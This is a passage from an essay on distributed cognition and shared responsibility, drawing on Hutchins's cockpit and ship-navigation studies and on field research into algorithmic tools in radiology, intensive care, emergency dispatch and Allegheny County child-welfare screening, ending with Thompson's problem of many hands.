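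The penalty for refusing can be as slight as paperwork. If each departure from the tool's suggestion required ten minutes of written justification, the caseworkers who cleared 60 files would have ten hours of writing to do, and those who suspended 340 people would have none. Under Bachrach and Baratz's definition, a caseworker who disagrees with the tool but suspends a claimant to avoid a reprimand is yielding to the power of whoever would issue it. Still, an office has good reason to ask for explanations. Athey and colleagues mention hiring managers who may want to discriminate by race or gender, which is easier if they never have to explain an override. One remedy listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to require a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that disagreeing takes no extra paperwork.

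A supervisor could meet these conditions for part of the batch without any more time. In the hour now spent signing, the supervisor could properly read 12 files chosen at random, and hold back the whole batch for checking if two of them were wrong. Because caseworkers wouldn't know which 12 the supervisor would pick, they would have a reason to prepare all 340 carefully. In Aghion and Tirole's model, interference discourages subordinates, but they limit that result to the search for good projects and accept that closer checking improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance what counts as doing wrong. Suspending someone without looking at her payslip is an example of such a known wrong. The scoring tool would still produce the same scores, but the people who maintain it could correct the matching if the supervisor sent them the errors.

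## How cockpit and ship crews think together

The caseworker, the supervisor and the scoring tool each did part of the work, so each could be said to have suspended the claimant. Another way to study such a process is to start with the whole group and follow the information through it, as the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins did with airline pilots and navy navigators. His fieldwork is a main source of distributed cognition, the view that people and artefacts can remember, calculate and do similar work as a group. Crews are a useful comparison for the benefits office because everyone on board knows who the captain is, yet the captain does only some of the thinking.

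*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) bases its theory on two principles. The first is that researchers should study whatever works together on a task as one system, which may extend beyond one person's head. The second is that they should expect thinking to involve objects that people move and things they say to each other, as well as symbols inside a brain. The work can spread among people, between people and their materials, and over time, as when the result of an early step changes what a later step requires.

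### Setting the speeds for a landing

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum speed, and an aeroplane that flies too far below it will stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. This minimum also depends on the aeroplane's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

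Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), follows this task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the second pilot reads the aeroplane's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 lb.
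2. The second pilot takes a booklet that has a printed card for every 2,000 lb, opens it at 122,000 lb and puts it where both pilots can see it.
3. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each slides four markers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial.
4. As the aeroplane slows and the needle nears a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The second pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.
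5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their own markers with the other dial and with the card, and confirm aloud that the markers are right.

| Marker | Meaning at 122,000 lb |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps in |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps in |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps at 15° |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with slats out and flaps at 40° |

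The pilots read the landing speed of 128 knots from a card instead of working it out. The card lists the speeds for a given weight, so a pilot who picks the right weight gets the right speeds. From then on the pilots hardly need the numbers, because they can see whether the needle has reached a marker. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the markers a memory aid, since they don't improve the pilots' memories. The pilots do a different and easier task, and the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

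Pilots also find uses for their instruments that nobody planned. A fifth, orange marker shows the target speed, and its base covers about ten knots on the dial. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer told Hutchins that the designers had chosen the width to avoid hiding more than one large tick on the scale.

Hutchins had a commercial pilot's licence and had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, and he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. But he calls the published version a "somewhat stylized account", because he took the procedures from an airline's manual to spare readers the technical detail of real flights. It is good evidence of how the task works when pilots follow the manual, but it does not show how often the cross-checks catch a mistake, which Hutchins did not count.

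The procedure also shows how much an early step can determine. If the second pilot opened the booklet at the card for a much lighter aeroplane, both pilots would set speeds that were too low. They would read them back correctly and find that the two dials matched each other and the card. The flying pilot would then call for the flaps at the wrong moments because the second pilot had chosen the wrong card perhaps twenty minutes earlier. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel, a few inches above.

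### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins began studying navigation almost by accident. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he boarded a US Navy ship in November 1980 to study the people who ran its steam engines, and spent most of a day on the bridge as the ship sailed to Seattle.

Near land, a crew has to plot the ship's position every few minutes, which is too much work for one person. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises the cycle. Two sailors each find a landmark through a telescopic sight and read its bearing, or direction, from a scale. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship should be where the lines cross. Hutchins points out that each step is trivial for the person who does it, but that the steps, done in the right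 order, amount to calculating the ship's position.

Two bearing lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so a misread bearing can produce a wrong position that looks good. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain that crews guard against this with a third line. Three accurate lines form a small triangle, and an error in one makes the triangle larger. If a sailor misreads the bearing of a landmark 2 km away by ten degrees, that line will miss the ship by about 350 metres.

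Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams corrected nearly all of the errors themselves, so an officer who saw only the final plotted positions would not have suspected how many there had been. They could do this partly because sailors start with the simplest job, taking bearings, and later move on to recording and plotting. Whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Sailors also watch and listen to each other. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of another of Hutchins's studies, the real division of labour looked very little like the official one because people often helped with each other's tasks. A list of posts on the bridge would therefore be a poor guide to who had contributed to a particular plotted position.

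It is still clear who is in command. The team supplies positions to the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement. Giere adds in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* that rank keeps the calculation going, because the navigator can give orders to the sailors who take the bearings and has to produce positions when the ship's pilot and captain need them.

Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the calculation without taking part. Seifert and Hutchins see the same strategy in the captain's role. Someone who isn't calculating can notice that a plotted position doesn't match the coastline. But this leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may catch an error later than someone doing the plotting would. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure this trade-off.

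A captain can therefore command work without doing it, and so can the supervisor in the benefits office. But the captain can watch the chart and listen to the reports while there is still time to turn the ship. The supervisor gets 340 names at the end and can't see how the caseworkers arrived at them.

### When the equipment failed

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes an unplanned case of shared work. As a large ship was entering a harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment, and the team had to keep calculating the ship's position without it. After a rather chaotic period of trying different calculations and different ways of sharing them out, the team settled into a stable new routine.

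Hutchins thought the team's new division of labour was the kind of solution one would hope for from a designer. The team had reached some of it through deliberate reflection, but much of it came about because each person adjusted to the task immediately in front of them. He concluded that the organisation found the solution before any participant did.

For example, a plotter might ask for numbers in the order that makes the arithmetic easiest, and a recorder might start having the next one ready. They would then have a new division of work that neither had proposed. This resembles what Weiss called decision accretion, but it would happen over minutes instead of months or years.

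The case shows that an arrangement nobody chose can shape results even when someone has the authority to stop it. An officer on the bridge who disliked the new routine could have ordered the team to stop, and a manager who notices that caseworkers have drifted into an odd way of sharing files can do the same. But that authority has no effect until someone notices the arrangement.

### Checks that share a source

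A cross-check can find an error only if the things people compare can differ. In a 1999 report for NASA, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins writes that error detection depends on comparing representations of the same thing from different sources or processes.

Suppose three people each check the same 1,000 records, all of which contain an error. If each person misses 10% of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error gets past all three (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three compare each record with a copy of itself, all 1,000 errors get through, however careful they are.

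The checks on the claimant with another woman's wages on her record were of the second kind. The claimant's score and the income on the caseworker's screen came from the same merged record, and the supervisor's batch repeated the caseworker's conclusion, so their agreement was not evidence that the wages were hers.

In the late 1980s, an airline tried to reduce altitude errors by having the pilot who enters a new altitude in the autopilot panel announce it, then point at the display until the other pilot reads the figure aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the opportunities to catch an error from four to eight. He does not report how many more errors crews caught, so it is easy to misjudge how well the check worked.

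The value of those extra opportunities depends on what the second pilot knows. A second pilot who heard the air traffic controller's instruction can spot a wrong figure, but one who didn't can only confirm that the display matches what the other pilot said. Hutchins recommends that both pilots listen to the controller whenever possible.

Sharing more information can also weaken a check. Seifert and Hutchins found that the sailors who took bearings often treated them as strings of three digits, and so reported directions that made no sense. An instrument that showed the full circle of directions would help them notice these errors. But a sailor who knows which bearings are plausible may also be more inclined to see a plausible one. A caseworker who sees a claim's rank before reading the file faces the same problem.

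One remedy is a second process with its own data. In a mariners' forum discussion of *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who saw this work on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 says Hutchins describes it accurately, but adds that another team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time. The crew could compare the two plots, and had a backup if visibility suddenly fell.

High rank doesn't make up for a lack of information. Hutchins cites an earlier study in which captains complained that they had trouble supervising first officers because they couldn't easily see, from their own seats, the computer display on which the first officer typed. Such a captain has formal authority over the entry but little effective authority until the first officer says what it is. Training that requires pilots to announce every change partly solves the problem, though Hutchins wonders how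 many such problems designers created.

### From shared thinking to shared authority

It is tempting to argue from these studies that the whole crew, with its instruments, is what decides:

1. The crew and its instruments work out the ship's position together, and no single member does it alone.
2. Working out a position is thinking, so the whole group thinks.
3. Whatever thinks its way to an action is the agent that chooses it.
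4. The whole group therefore chooses the action, and authority belongs to the group instead of any member.

Blomberg separates several claims that this argument treats as one. One can accept that researchers should study thinking in real workplaces, that a crew and its tools carry out a computation, and even that one person's thinking can extend into a tool, without agreeing that the crew as a whole is an agent. Blomberg also finds that last claim in Hutchins's work. Hutchins credits the navigation team with perception, memory and even confirmation bias, and argues that these words are more than metaphors. But Hutchins is writing about cognition, and extending his claim to authority goes beyond that.

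Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, reject the second step, arguing that being connected to a process does not make something part of it. In a thermostat, a metal strip expands and so controls a heater, but the expansion happens only in the strip. The heart pumps blood through the kidneys, but only the kidneys filter it. They call this mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy" in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*.

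They add that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas marks and dials have only the meaning people assign them. By that standard, a marker at 227 knots is not a memory. They conclude that Hutchins studied naturally occurring computation, and that only the part of it inside people's heads is cognition.

Adams and Aizawa's objection is strongest against the idea that a tool thinks. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply by the philosopher Andy Clark, quotes their joke that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. But Hutchins claims that the cockpit as a whole remembers, and a whole can do things that none of its parts can. Adams and Aizawa also doubt that any science could cover people together with tools as different as photo albums, address books and string around a finger. Hutchins's work gives some reason to think one could, at least for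 crews, because the same conditions help explain how people catch errors in a cockpit and on a ship's bridge.

This dispute has limited bearing on questions of authority. If a pilot puts a marker in the wrong place, the crew may extend the flaps at the wrong speed whether or not the marker counts as a memory.

Giere accepts the second step and rejects the third. He agrees that a ship's crew and its instruments form a distributed cognitive system, but sees no need to attribute a mind to the system, since scientists can use the word "cognition" for processes that extend beyond minds. He thinks no fact yet settles whether extended minds exist, and that researchers will settle the question, if at all, by finding out which concepts make for the best science. Giere (2006), in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, uses the example of the Hubble Space Telescope to argue that only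 the people in such a system are sources of agency. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, similarly argues that an object is not morally responsible for an outcome just because the outcome could not have happened without it.

Hutchins still has a good case that studying individuals one at a time misses something important. A team whose members often make mistakes can produce positions that are nearly always right, and can develop a division of labour that no member had thought of. An investigator who looked only for the person at fault might never notice a badly placed display. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, contrast two views of what brings the parts of a cognitive system together. Clark thinks that an extended cognitive system always centres on a living organism, while Hutchins emphasises cultural practices.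 The cockpit supports Hutchins's view, since the routine that joins card, dials and pilots comes from regulations and airline policy, and continues when the pilots change.

Even so, the fourth step does not follow. The committee that closed a library did so under a voting rule, which would work just as well if its members voted by post and never spoke. Two pilots think together throughout a landing, but the captain remains in command. Without a rule like the committee's, shared thinking does not give a group formal authority. It can spread effective authority, because the person who picks the card and the person who reads out the bearing both affect what the ship or aeroplane does.

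### What following the information can establish

Hollan and colleagues call their method cognitive ethnography. Researchers observe people at work, interview them, record them on video and learn enough of the trade to understand what they see. They can then establish who saw which number, when and in what form, and who could have compared it with something else. In the benefits office, an observer could follow the wrong wages from the merging tool to the payment software and note each desk where someone had a second source to check them against.

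*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) recommends distributed cognition as one basis for designing workplaces that use AI. It points out that the standard models of automation tend to pair one person with one machine, whereas complex operations involve several teams and many tools.

A study of this kind needs a limit, since everything connects to something else. Giere includes in the system whatever affected which result came out, and leaves out whatever only made it possible to get a result. The particle accelerator he studied in Indiana ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States. He leaves out the mines but includes the person at the controls who kept the beam steady. By this test, the benefits office's sorting rule is part of the decision process, but its electricity supply is not.

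The method can also reveal what a new tool takes away. Many newer cockpits replaced the round airspeed dial with a moving strip of numbers. The strip gives the speed accurately, but pilots can no longer tell without looking directly at it whether they are flying fast or slow for the aeroplane. Hutchins's NASA report mentions at least one fatal accident linked to pilots losing track of their speed on such a display. A list of the instruments' functions would have shown no change, because both indicate airspeed.

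Observation has limits even as a guide to influence. Hollan and colleagues acknowledge that their data sometimes leave several explanations open, and they suggest experiments to choose between them. Button (1997) reviewed *Cognition in the Wild* and admired its account of navigation, but found it "uneasily moored" beside the book's proposals for cognitive science. A reader can accept the account without the proposals, and the account is enough for tracing a wrong bearing or a wrong wage record.

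Recordings of a crew at work may not show who had the right to decide. One ship's standing orders might let the navigator order a change of course, while another's let the navigator only recommend one. If the conning officer on the second ship always follows the recommendation, recordings from the two bridges could be almost identical, with the same bearings, the same lines on the chart and the same turn. An observer would learn the difference by reading the standing orders or by seeing the conning officer refuse a recommendation.

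## AI tools in hospitals and child welfare offices

The charts and speed cards on the ships and aeroplanes Hutchins studied gave crews facts. Many newer tools also offer a judgement, such as a warning that an X-ray shows a fracture or that a child is likely to end up in foster care. Observational studies of people using these tools in hospitals and public offices give some idea of how far the tools determine the result and who can still change it.

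### A second reader that radiologists half trust

S. G. and Lyytinen (2025), in *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, applied Hutchins's approach to a Midwestern hospital department with 250 radiologists. Over 15 months they observed more than 50 hours of work in the rooms where radiologists read scans, and interviewed more than 20 of them. The AI tools added alerts and heatmaps to the images and patient records that radiologists already used. One radiologist complained of starting a scan "biased already" because the alert came first. The tools could also make an impressive catch and then miss an obvious fracture, so radiologists had to keep judging how far to believe them, work that a list of the tools' functions would leave out.

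Radiologists using the tools still settled the diagnosis, and a colleague could challenge their reading. But some junior radiologists waited for the AI to confirm what they saw, and others met resistance for trusting it. The AI could therefore have contributed far more to one report than to another with the same wording. These are early findings from an ongoing study, which has no count of how often the AI changed a reading.

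Earlier research had found large differences between departments. Lebovitz and colleagues studied three groups of diagnostic radiologists at a large American hospital. All three officially had AI assistance, but only one consistently used the AI's results in its final judgements, and its radiologists had developed ways of questioning results that differed from their own. In the other two groups, the AI had little effect on the diagnosis. The newer study found that reliance can also vary with seniority within a department.

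### Treatment plans in intensive care

Before showing anyone an AI tool, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, watched how intensive-care teams already made decisions. They were interested in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Two researchers joined six teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. A team usually had four to ten members and saw five to ten patients in about two hours. Nurses and trainees described each patient and recommended treatment, the group discussed it, and a senior clinician approved the plan.

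The approval officially settled the treatment, but often only temporarily. Clinicians frequently gave a small amount of fluid and used the patient's response to decide what to do next, and anyone who noticed a poor response could reopen the decision. A record of who approved each plan would also leave out the nurses and trainees whose reports and recommendations shaped it.

The researchers then gave 25 doctors in specialist training four written cases based on real patients, three with an AI display and one without. One patient was a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid in his body. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, but not every display recommended them. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Chance could explain part of the difference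 because the groups are small, but the result fits what political scientists say about agenda setting, that presenting an option can change the choice even if nobody recommends it.

A tool can also influence people who don't agree with it. One display flagged that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked further and decided that the problem had resolved, so they were willing to give more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Measuring the tool's influence by how often doctors agreed with it would miss this effect.

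Older hospital tools often failed to reach the people making the decision. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, designed a tool to help hospitals decide which patients should receive an implanted heart pump. They drew on earlier fieldwork showing that senior physicians made these decisions while nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators used the computers. The senior physicians also chose which patients the team would discuss at its meeting, so they set the agenda, as the scoring tool does in the benefits office.

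Yang and colleagues took their design to three hospitals and interviewed nine senior physicians and eight mid-level clinicians. At one hospital, staff sat by rank around a 40-seat table and only those near the head joined the discussion. The researchers put a survival forecast in the corner of the meeting's slides, hoping that junior staff could point to it instead of claiming to know better than a senior physician.

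Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, software that estimated the risk of sepsis in emergency patients at Duke University Hospital. Nurses monitored its alerts and phoned the physicians, who decided on treatment. The nurses had to persuade someone of higher rank to take a warning seriously, work that a diagram of the process might reduce to an arrow from the software to the physician. The physician could reject the warning only after a nurse had delivered it. The later intensive-care experiment adds some evidence about how doctors reason once they have the information.

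### From the emergency call to the hospital

Ambulance crews depend on information that has passed through several people. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States about the process from the first call to the handover at the hospital. The clinicians rarely used AI during an emergency, so the study mostly describes the process to which new AI tools would be added. Nineteen of them said that information became distorted on its way to the crew.

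In one dispatch system, a toe injury and an amputation both reach the crew as "injury major". A technician who received these calls had several times been sent to treat abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. The category affects what a crew prepares for, but the crew can correct it on reaching the patient. Crews also compare the radio message with written notes and reassess every patient, and the category doesn't show this work. Some agencies already use AI to interpret emergency calls, though one technician said it asked only very basic questions.

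Clinicians sometimes have to make choices before all of them can see the patient. One clinician in a remote area wanted to send for a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet arrived said no. She had heard about the patient only through a third person, so neither clinician could check the other's reasoning directly. Information can be lost again at the hospital, where staff may send a seriously ill patient to the waiting room unless the crew argues against it.

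Nine of the 25 clinicians worried about who would be liable if an AI contributed to harm. One expected to take the blame for following a protocol that an AI had wrongly suggested. The interviews record what clinicians remember and fear, but they can't establish how often such failures happen or how a court would treat them.

### Screening reports about children

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener collects information, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate the family. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The highest scores for the risk that a child will be removed from home carry the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning the family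 should be investigated. A supervisor can override the label by giving written reasons.

In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says that screeners and supervisors keep their discretion in every case. To see how they used that discretion, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half in total, or about six minutes each. That is far longer than the ten seconds the supervisor in the benefits office has, and these supervisors could also send a report back for more information.

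For more than a year, a software fault made the tool read some facts about families as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals to test whether the workers noticed the bad scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the office investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others.

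The later investigations suggest that the workers were right to be suspicious. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Kawakami and colleagues report that the caseworkers who investigate families do not see the score. If that was also true during the fault, the caseworkers' judgement was a more independent check than a second look at the score.

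Screeners could still hear the caller's account and look up the correct facts in the county's records, whereas the caseworker in the benefits office saw the same wrong wages that had raised the claimant's score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the Allegheny screeners had learned to judge cases before the tool arrived. That experience may not last, since only four of the nine screeners said they had ever done the job without the tool when Kawakami and colleagues visited.

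The workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They showed clear signs of correcting inflated scores only in the highest range. The office still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. A family with a slightly lower score could still need an investigation, so the 57% is not an error rate and does not show how many families the office investigated because of the fault.

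The tool changed which families the county investigated, although the overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the share was stable because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. After the tool was introduced, the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, and fell among cases with low and moderate scores. As in the benefits office, whether one family is investigated can depend on other families' scores. A supervisor can change the result for the family whose case they are reviewing, but doesn't control the trade-off between families.

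### The work behind the score

Kawakami and colleagues saw that screeners not only compared the score with the file but also worked out why someone had made a report, for instance whether separated parents were repeatedly reporting each other. Repeated reports can raise the score even when the child is safe. In one case, the father's record seemed to have raised the score, but a screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the tool.

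The county told workers little about how the tool calculated its scores, partly to stop them from manipulating it, so they tried to find out for themselves. Screeners guessed scores as a game, and some workers ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. One worker avoided listing too many kinds of allegation if doing so might raise the score unfairly, and so helped to determine the advice the tool was supposed to provide.

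This unofficial work may help explain a finding about race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison after the county supplied better data. The table gives the revised shares of children whose cases the office investigated, or would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

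| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone, hypothetically | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the tool's scores alone would have produced. But the gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced, so the workers may mostly have kept the tool from making it worse. The tool-only figures also assume that every score of 15 or more would lead to an investigation, and in the original analysis that cut-off produced one of the widest gaps of any the researchers tried. The new data also reversed an earlier result that the tool was more accurate than the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can settle which was better.

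Tools can correct workers too. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The effect in another office may depend on its workers' training and beliefs.

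### What an override rate can show

An agency might try to show that its staff are in control by reporting how often they override the tool. In Allegheny County, that rate depends heavily on what one counts. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors chose not to investigate 21% of children with the mandatory label. The rate calculated from De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures was 34% for all cases that displayed the label and 43% for those that displayed it by mistake. Cheng and colleagues counted children and used corrected scores, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues counted cases and used the labels that workers saw. The two studies cover overlapping periods but also selected their cases differently.

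Even if everyone calculated the rate the same way, it would not show why people agreed. Several Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to override the tool too often. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and some workers admitted that they had followed a high score against their own judgement. Others may have followed the score to avoid writing an explanation, which they found tedious. In the county's data, these cases would look the same as those in which the supervisor was convinced by the score.

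The intensive-care experiment has an example of the opposite. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to take the man in his seventies off one of his drugs agreed, so the override rate was zero. But most doctors who saw a different display, or none, also thought he should come off the drug. The six doctors' agreement is therefore poor evidence that they deferred to the AI.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 warnings from a tool, 100 of which are wrong, and each office overrides 100. Staff in the first office override 80 wrong warnings and 20 correct ones. Staff in the second override warnings at random, so on average they override 10 wrong ones and 90 correct ones. Both offices have an override rate of 10%, but the first leaves 20 wrong warnings in place and the second leaves about 90.

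It is more useful to compare how often people reject wrong outputs with how often they reject correct ones. The Allegheny fault made this comparison possible by accident. Deliberately giving workers false scores about real families would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise, but an office could add false scores to closed cases in a training exercise. Staff would probably take more care if they knew it was a test, so the results might overstate how well they judge scores in their normal work.

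Another approach is to ask people for their own answer before they see the tool's. In *Who Goes First*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers at once, and others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

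Asking people for a first answer did not lengthen the task, and it produces a record of who changed their mind. But it also seems to make people more attached to that answer, which can be a disadvantage when the tool is better than they are, as it was on average in this experiment. An office could measure deference by using the method on only a sample of cases.

The evidence from Allegheny County suggests that people do not always follow software. The workers had information from outside the tool, time to use it and a way to override the score, and they corrected many mistakes. They also sometimes gave in to pressure. A person's presence in the process is therefore weak evidence of control unless the agency can also show what that person knew and was free to do.

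### When the software leaves one choice

Software can also limit people by removing options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each emergency, the screen showed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, the AI left six, four, two or one selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe.

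In the first nine emergencies, a correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had less causal influence and knew less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The paper's detailed results show a difference in ratings of the AI between the one-action and six-action groups, although its summary reports that these ratings did not change.

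Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove unsafe options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing options improved decisions only when a single action was left, and that restriction was also the one that made people feel less responsible. People in that group chose more accurately and more quickly than everyone else.

Feeling responsible is also different from being able to prevent harm. Nobody could save the drone in the tenth emergency, yet people given two or more actions felt more responsible than those given one. They may have been thinking partly of the earlier emergencies, in which they had made more mistakes. Even so, an interface could make people feel responsible by giving them a choice that doesn't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

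Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The AI had left a correct action available in nine of the ten emergencies, and rejecting everything could not resolve the situation, so this low rate does not by itself show deference. The participants were also unlikely to be drone experts, and no real drone was at risk. The researchers did not ask them about the company operating the drone, so the experiment did not measure how much of the blame they would have given to the company for putting them in that position.

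## The problem of many hands

How responsible people feel is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. Suppose the merging tool attached another woman's wages to the claimant's record, so the benefits office stopped the claimant's money for six weeks and she lost her tenancy. An engineer wrote the matching rule, a caseworker believed the record, a supervisor signed the batch, and a director kept the arrangement going, so each can blame the other three.

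Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He thought the two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group, both distorted the idea of responsibility.

### Blaming the boss or blaming everyone

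The hierarchical solution fails because superiors only partly control the people below them. The director, for example, may never have heard of the matching rule. The solution can also protect the people at fault. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for culprits.

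The collective solution ignores differences between people. Under it, a caseworker who had warned managers about mixed-up records would be as guilty as one who had noticed and kept quiet. Thompson has no objection to fining an organisation, which may be best able to pay compensation and make reforms, but he objects to stopping there. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. In its report, it cited a "failure of imagination" and complained that "information was not shared", so a reader cannot tell who should have shared it or whose job to redesign.

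One of the commission's chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. That is a serious practical reason, but Thompson's point still partly holds, because an investigation can establish who did what without punishing anyone.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, sets out four strategies that a court, parliament or other outside body can use to make someone answer for an organisation's conduct. He distinguishes holding the organisation itself to account from holding any member to account for all of its conduct, though both can be called "collective".

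| Strategy | Who would answer for the lost tenancy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The benefits office as a legal body | Nobody learns which official was at fault |
| Hierarchical | The director, who can then question the managers below | The penalty may far exceed the director's own fault |
| Collective | Any member of staff | A junior clerk is as exposed as the director |
| Individual | Each person, for their own contribution | An outsider must work out what each person did |

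Bovens considers the individual strategy the fairest way to judge people. In a fraud case at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it would distinguish the director who ordered secret accounts from the finance head who condoned them and from a statistician who merely processed data. The collective strategy suits only a few bodies, such as a small cabinet whose members decide together.

The individual strategy also takes the most work, partly because staff keep changing. This turnover produces what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". New officials follow rules written by people who have left, and they leave before anyone discovers how their own rules turned out.

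### Four excuses

Thompson's own solution is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) argues that this standard applies more widely within organisations than people assume, if nobody accepts the familiar excuses too easily.

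The supervisor might say, "If I hadn't signed, another supervisor would have." This is often true, because organisations can replace people. But if it excuses the first supervisor, it also excuses the second, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adjusts the test for causes so that an act counts if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the result. If two supervisors sign a batch when one signature is enough, neither signature is necessary, but each would have been necessary without the other, so both are causes. Formal models of responsibility make this kind of test more precise.

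The caseworker might say, "I only made a recommendation." Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on Thompson's 1980 paper, reports that he judged advisers by their influence. A caseworker whose supervisor signs everything has a great deal of influence. A technician who keeps the bank's computers running can much more plausibly claim to be too remote from the suspension to share the blame.

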